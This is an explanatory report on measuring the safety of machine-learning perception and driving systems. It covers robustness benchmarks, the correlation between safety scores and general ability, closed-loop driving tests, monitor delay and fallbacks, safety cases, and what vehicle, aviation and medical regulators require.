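A network can improve on one safety measure and get worse on another. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) scored several training methods on five measures: errors on corrupted images, label changes between similar frames, errors under deliberate attack, calibration, and detection of unfamiliar images. The table gives results for CIFAR-100. Lower is better except in the last column.

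| Training method | Corruption error | Flip rate | Attack error | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 51.5 | 11.3 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

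Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, more than halved the calibration error but lowered the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by six points. An engineer who looked only at calibration would have chosen Mixup over AugMix and got a worse detector. Outlier exposure improved detection but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images.

PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and with patterns that strongly activate a network's units, and keeps the photographs' original labels. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the fractals and patterns add complex structure that simple noise lacks. PixMix improved all five measures, so improving one does not have to worsen another. AugMix also improved all five on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the detection AUROC from 91.9% to 89.2%.

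A method can improve every safety measure without reaching a safe level on each. Classifiers trained with PixMix still misclassified 92.9% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images, and on ImageNet the attacks reduced the accuracy of every tested method to zero. The unfamiliar images were also mostly very different from the training images (far-OOD), such as noise, textures, house numbers and scenes.

### Safety or general ability?

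If a robustness score rises whenever a model becomes more accurate, it may not measure anything separate from accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by correlating many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. For vision, it used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of ability, and it reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

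| Benchmark | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | 97.9% |
| Deliberate attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Brier score | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 15.2% |

Ranking models by ImageNet-A gives almost the same order as ranking them by ordinary accuracy. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-A, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

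The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. If c is a model's confidence and a the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score averages

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term measures calibration error, and the second shrinks as answers become more reliable. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its score is 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Model B is right 98% of the time but also always reports 90%, so its score is 0.0064 + 0.0196 = 0.026. Lower is better, so B has the better score despite its worse calibration. A does better on RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone.

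Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, as one would expect of a car that recognises more pedestrians, whether or not its makers call the improvement "safety". They object mainly to spending safety research on problems that larger models will solve anyway, and to companies taking credit for safety work they haven't done. They also argue that capable systems can do more harm in the wrong hands, but this applies less to an obstacle detector than to a chatbot.

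The high correlation is therefore a problem for someone choosing a research topic, but not necessarily for someone choosing a vision model for a car. The buyer needs to know how many dangerous errors remain, which a correlation can't show. The paper did not test benchmarks for anomaly detection, so we can't tell from its results whether those benchmarks measure something separate. They may do so in part, since the earlier finding was that more accurate ResNet-50 networks did not detect unfamiliar images better.

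### From ImageNet to practical tasks

General ability on a benchmark also has to carry over to the intended task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 network designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six practical tasks. They chose tasks whose images came from scientific, medical or commercial work instead of web searches. The table shows the average rise in each task's score for every ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy, among designs with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. All scores run from 0 to 100.

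| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Classifying human proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals from camera traps | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.0 |

The networks had not reached the best possible score on the eye-disease task, so a ceiling can't explain the result there. The winning competition entry scored 0.936 for agreement with clinicians, while the ResNet-50 that Fang and colleagues improved with larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data scored 0.896. Better training data helped more than a better ImageNet design, as the deeper ResNet-152 scored only 0.890 with similar changes.

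This result differs from the accuracy line, on which models with better ordinary accuracy usually had better accuracy on shifted images. Those models were tested on the same labels without further training, whereas each network in this study learned a new task from new images and so lost much of its earlier advantage. The study mostly predates today's large pretrained models. A CLIP model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet did better on the camera traps than the older designs, so the pattern may be weaker for newer models.

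### From perception scores to driving

In an open-loop test, researchers score a model's output on recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its errors affect what it sees next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar object detectors in the same simulated car, driving 36 routes with each and keeping the rest of the software the same.

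Vehicles drove better when their detectors had higher average precision, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign). Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation with collisions to 0.96. Scores based on how far detection errors changed the planned path had weaker correlations with collisions, at 0.77 or below, although their designers meant them to reflect driving more closely.

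This is good evidence that a more capable perception system makes a car safer in ordinary traffic. But the detectors were trained on lidar scans recorded in the same simulator, and the car received perfect information about lanes and traffic lights. The test therefore gives little evidence about safety in fog absent from the training data or with a sofa in the road. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner, and another might react differently to the same errors.

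For complete driving models, some open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance much better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested both ways. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the recorded reference path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which was not statistically significant. A combined score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

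NAVSIM's collision component had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. These results don't show that collision scores fail to predict collisions, because the closed-loop score rewards finishing the route and the models' collision scores varied little, from 97.8% to 99.5%.

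*iPad* (2025) found that, among saved versions of a single driving model, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. This is probably because the recorded cars in open-loop tests do not react to the model. If the model brakes early, the car behind it continues as recorded, although a real driver would slow down.

### Severity, warning time and the fallback

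Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong labels equally, even though a car may still brake if it labels a cyclist "pedestrian" and may not if it labels the cyclist "shadow". A monitor's detection rate also ignores severity, so a monitor that catches nine harmless mistakes and misses one fatal one has a detection rate of 90%.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead judges a monitor by its effect on the whole system: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. Suppose a car without a monitor makes ten dangerous errors. With a monitor, three of those errors still lead to danger, and the car also stops 40 times for no reason. A designer has to decide whether removing seven hazards is worth the 40 extra stops.

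Warning time can matter more than a small difference in detection rate. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If an alarm starts the brakes 20 metres from an obstacle, the car stops in time. If the alarm starts them half a second later, the car is 13 metres away and hits the obstacle. At 10 frames per second, the two detectors differ by five frames, which would barely change an average over a long video. In the Tesla crashes, some alerts came immediately before the impact.

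*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated control tasks, reports that the best detector can depend on whether detectors are ranked by AUROC, FPR95 or delay. A detector may separate normal and anomalous moments well but take too long to pass its alarm threshold. *EvoEye* (2026) includes timing in its test of driving monitors by counting a success only if the monitor gives several warnings in a row before the collision. It sets thresholds at false positive rates of 1% and 5% per frame. At ten frames a second, even the 1% rate would mean 360 falsely flagged frames an hour.

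Finally, an alarm prevents harm only if the car acts on it. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this by letting its monitors trigger the brakes in simulation, and points out that some other failure detectors have been tested only on fixed test sets. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulation in which animals cross the road in front of a car. A rule-based monitor detected the conflict and requested braking, which a detection benchmark would count as a success, but the planner gave its original path a higher score and the car drove on. It braked later and still hit the animals.

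## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Even a correct alarm may be useless if the planner can overrule the monitor, as in the simulated animal crossing. Safety engineers therefore design the system as a whole. They define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate, and add a runtime monitor that can trigger a fallback. They also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the combination is safe enough.

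### How a safety case works

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that tests can support. Suppose a company claims that its driverless car will cause no more than one death per 10 million hours in fog. Its records suggest that fog hides something important once every 100 hours, that the vision system then errs dangerously 1% of the time, and that one uncaught error in ten would be fatal. Without a monitor, the expected rate is

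0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 deaths per hour,

which is 100 times the target. The monitor and fallback must therefore prevent at least 99% of the dangerous errors. If each works 99.5% of the time, they just meet the target.

Each number needs its own evidence, such as driving records for the frequency of fog and track tests for the fallback. A detector's AUROC on a benchmark doesn't establish any of these numbers. A reviewer would also ask whether the company measured the error rate in real or artificial fog, and whether the monitor uses the same camera as the vision system, since fog could then blind both.

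### From a foggy frame to a standstill

The fallback also has to finish in time. For example, a driverless car might enter fog at 50 km/h with a camera that records ten frames a second. The braking figures below come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. The other times are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
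|---|---|---|
| The camera records and sends a frame | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| The network processes it and the monitor scores it | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| The monitor waits for two more frames to confirm | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| The software chooses to stop | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| The brakes start to act | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Braking builds up to 4 m/s² | 0.30 s | 4.1 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill | 3.32 s | 22.1 m |
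| Total | 4.12 s | 33 m |

The regulation usually limits deceleration in a planned safety stop to 4 m/s². If the fog hides everything beyond 30 metres, a vehicle braking at that rate could not stop in time to avoid an obstacle that appears at the edge of view. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in 25 metres. If the vehicle slowed to 40 km/h as soon as the fog appeared, it could then stop in 23 metres at 4 m/s². The monitor is therefore most useful if it detects poor visibility before an obstacle appears.

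A human fallback needs more time. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes three seconds to understand an alert and press the brake travels another 42 metres before the car starts to slow.

Stopping can be dangerous too, because a car that stops in a traffic lane in fog may be hit from behind. The EU regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The car may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

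### What a second kind of sensor adds

A monitor can detect that fog has blocked a camera's view, but it can't show what is behind the fog. Radar often can, because its radio waves pass through fog much better than light does. Radar also measures an object's speed directly, but its resolution is low, and a stopped car can look like a bridge or a road sign in its data. Lidar measures shape more precisely but uses light, so thick fog affects it as well.

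Suppose a camera misses one vehicle in 100 in fog and a radar misses one in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss one vehicle in 2,000. If heavy spray makes both fail on one vehicle in 500, the combined miss rate is at least four times as high. Engineers therefore gain most from sensors that fail for different reasons.

Combining two sensors also requires a rule for when they disagree. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rare, but in this example it misses about 6% of vehicles. A second sensor also requires more hardware, calibration and computing.

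According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla introduced its monitor for poor camera visibility as part of its move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Such a monitor can warn that the camera is unreliable, as radar did, but it can't replace radar's second measurement of the vehicle ahead.

### Harm without a broken part

Traditional car safety engineering concentrates on faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed processor, and the main standard for these is ISO 26262. But a camera facing low sun may be working as designed when the software misses a vehicle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm, which engineers call a failure of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

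In ISO 21448, a "triggering condition" is a feature of a situation that sets off dangerous behaviour. Low sun is a triggering condition if it makes the software lose track of the vehicle ahead. The underlying weakness is the software's poor performance in glare, which may have gone unnoticed through months of cloudy weather.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test known hazards and reduce them by improving the vision system, adding a sensor or narrowing the ODD. The harder aim is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous situations. Long road trials, varied simulations and incident reports reveal some of them. Waymo's drive into floodwater, for example, revealed one such hazard.

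Nobody can count unknown situations directly, but a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate gives some idea of how many incidents they will cause. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of incidents).

If a fleet has recorded 500 incidents and 20 kinds have occurred just once, about 4% of the next incidents should be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it may be far too low when the fleet moves to a snowier city. It also misses incidents that the cars fail to record.

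ISO 21448 lets the developer set the acceptable level of remaining risk, but the developer has to justify it. The EU's driverless-vehicle regulation calls the same idea "operational safety", and lists missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight among the possible causes of risk.

### Standards for machine learning and autonomy

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends these car standards to components that use machine learning. The developer must turn a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for the model and its data. For example, if a car must stop for pedestrians at dusk, the team needs a requirement for detecting them in low light, enough suitable training images, and separate test images. The specification also covers monitoring after release, when conditions may drift from the training data. It gives a process for choosing metrics but sets no universal pass mark.

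UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is mainly about the safety case for an autonomous product. It contains long lists of hazards and possible gaps that the developer must either address or explain why they don't apply. It also calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show in service that part of the safety case was wrong. In the fog example, one indicator could be the number of obstacles that radar detects and the camera misses. If that number is higher than the safety case assumed, the company has to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

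### The questions for Tesla

The US car-safety regulator has been much more specific about what it wants to know. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, is part of its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after crashes in glare, fog and dust. For each version of the system since 2020, the agency asked Tesla for

- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises the problem
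- the time from recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage
- the time from initial detection to any alert
- the time from the alert to disengagement
- any braking or steering at or before disengagement
- the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

The separate intervals show which step takes longest. Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a dust cloud. The system recognises the problem four seconds after the cloud comes into view, alerts the driver half a second later, and disengages two seconds after that. The car travels 125 metres before the system alerts the driver. A faster alert would save at most half a second, while earlier recognition could save up to four.

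The last question is the hardest because Tesla can list only the conditions in which its monitor is known to have failed. The answer would still show whether the company knows of gaps that drivers of its cars do not.

NHTSA also asked for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the visibility monitor, it requested the decision threshold, the numbers of correct and false detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. These figures would show the detection rate at the threshold Tesla uses, which an AUROC doesn't show. NHTSA also asked whether updates meant to reduce false braking had caused more missed detections.

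Some questions concerned the driver's role in the fallback. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asked for the evidence behind that decision. It also asked whether public statements matched the system's abilities, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which gives a driver who believes it little reason to watch for fog. The agency also requested internal material about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", because it seemed relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

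The letter is a demand for information, so it sets no maximum delay or minimum detection rate. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of the 24 answers. The answers on timing, detection distances and the monitor's errors were still due on 12 August. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the most useful figures may never become public.

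### Driverless vehicles in Europe

The EU regulation requires a driverless car to recognise when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), and to make a safety stop when it does. The manufacturer sets these limits, which include rain, snow, fog and light levels. The rule for driver assistance, where a person supervises, is much weaker. The UN regulation on these systems, as published on EUR-Lex, allows that they may not recognise some environmental conditions and relies on the driver to stay in control. A car that fails to detect fog could therefore break the driverless rule but still be acceptable as a driver-assistance system.

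The European Commission also set some firm numbers. A driverless car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any car speed up to 60 km/h. (The Uber car in Tempe was going slightly faster than that when it hit the pedestrian, although the general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions has no such limit.) For a road user who cuts in front, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

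v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to build up. With β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, this gives 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

For overall safety, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. Road tests alone could hardly verify that a system meets this limit. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show it with 95% confidence. At its October 2025 pace and an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's fleet would take almost six years to drive that long, and a major software update in that time would weaken the evidence. Manufacturers therefore have to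 rely partly on simulation and argument.

For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority. The car must avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path at speeds of up to 30 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. This amending regulation also makes unlimited production of cars with automated parking possible, whereas other driverless vehicles are limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

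### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are a technical regulation that countries can write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation would be blocked only if more than a fifth of them did.

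The rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, operate an audited safety management system, and report serious incidents after release. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. One provision requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it doesn't specify how many kilometres or what kinds of fog to test.

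Governments are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists papers from an October meeting in Sydney. In one, the UK raised open questions about what a car must do after a safety stop or when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). In another, the UK noted that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

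The UN rules do not automatically change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, and to give written notice if it can't. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has published a mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

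### The EU AI Act, aircraft and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but sets no threshold for error rates or for performance on unfamiliar inputs.

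The EU postponed these obligations in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. One reason for the delay was to let companies have the technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws, but future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account.

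The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The guidance calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the ODD, both in their range of values and in their distribution, and so addresses anomalous inputs more directly than Article 15 does. The applicant chooses the detection metric. Under the ordinary rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once per billion flight hours. If a landing system gave a dangerously wrong position once per 1,000 hours, its safeguards could miss no more than about one in a million of those errors to meet this limit.

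The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also does not specify a metric in its general guidance, which is not legally binding. A draft from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance for relevant patient groups and plan for changes in the data after release. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a company describe changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each must pass. A company could use such a plan to retrain a retinal tool for a new camera without applying again.

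The evidence for individual devices can include performance thresholds. In 2018, the FDA authorised an autonomous system that detects diabetic eye disease. Its main trial set minimum targets of detecting 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing 82.5% of those without it. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Such targets are easier to set for one disease and one camera than for all the situations a self-driving car might encounter.

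### Fixed thresholds or a reasoned case

| Rules | Named thresholds | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU driverless vehicles | Collision avoidance in set situations; an indicative death rate | ODD limits and the monitor's design |
| UN driverless vehicles | No overall performance figure | The evidence in the safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | The accuracy metric and level, which the developer must disclose |
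| EASA guidance | Failure rates from general aircraft rules | Metrics for the model and its monitor |
| FDA guidance | None in general | Targets for each device, subject to FDA review |

None of these regimes sets a minimum AUROC, a maximum FPR95 or a maximum corruption error. That is reasonable, because those scores depend heavily on the choice of test images and provide little information about delay or false alarms in use.

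Fixed thresholds allow different testers to reach the same verdict and prevent a company from choosing the measure on which it does best. Sidley notes that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. But developers can tune a system to a published test, and a list of tests can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. A car that passes every pedestrian test in the EU regulation could still fail to recognise an unexpected obstacle, such as a sofa.

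A safety case can cover the particular roads, weather and sensors of one system, and it requires the developer to look for hazards that the regulator has not listed. AAMVA (2026), the US association of state vehicle administrators, supported the UN draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive rules. But the developer selects the evidence in a safety case, so a reviewer must be skilled enough to notice what is missing. This is harder when a single network handles everything from camera image to steering. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that such systems give limited insight into their decisions and make accidents difficult to explain.

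Reports from vehicles in service can show that a safety argument is weak, ideally before anyone is hurt. In another of the Sydney papers, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. Tracking this distance could help a regulator notice that a fleet is becoming riskier, but crashes are so rare that most of the individual moments it flagged would be harmless.

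Regulators could also standardise the measurements without setting a pass mark. If every developer had to report the same delay data that NHTSA requested from Tesla, separately for fog, glare and dust, reviewers could compare safety cases and check whether each fallback had enough time to respond. The acceptable delay would still depend on the car's speed and on whether software or a person has to respond.
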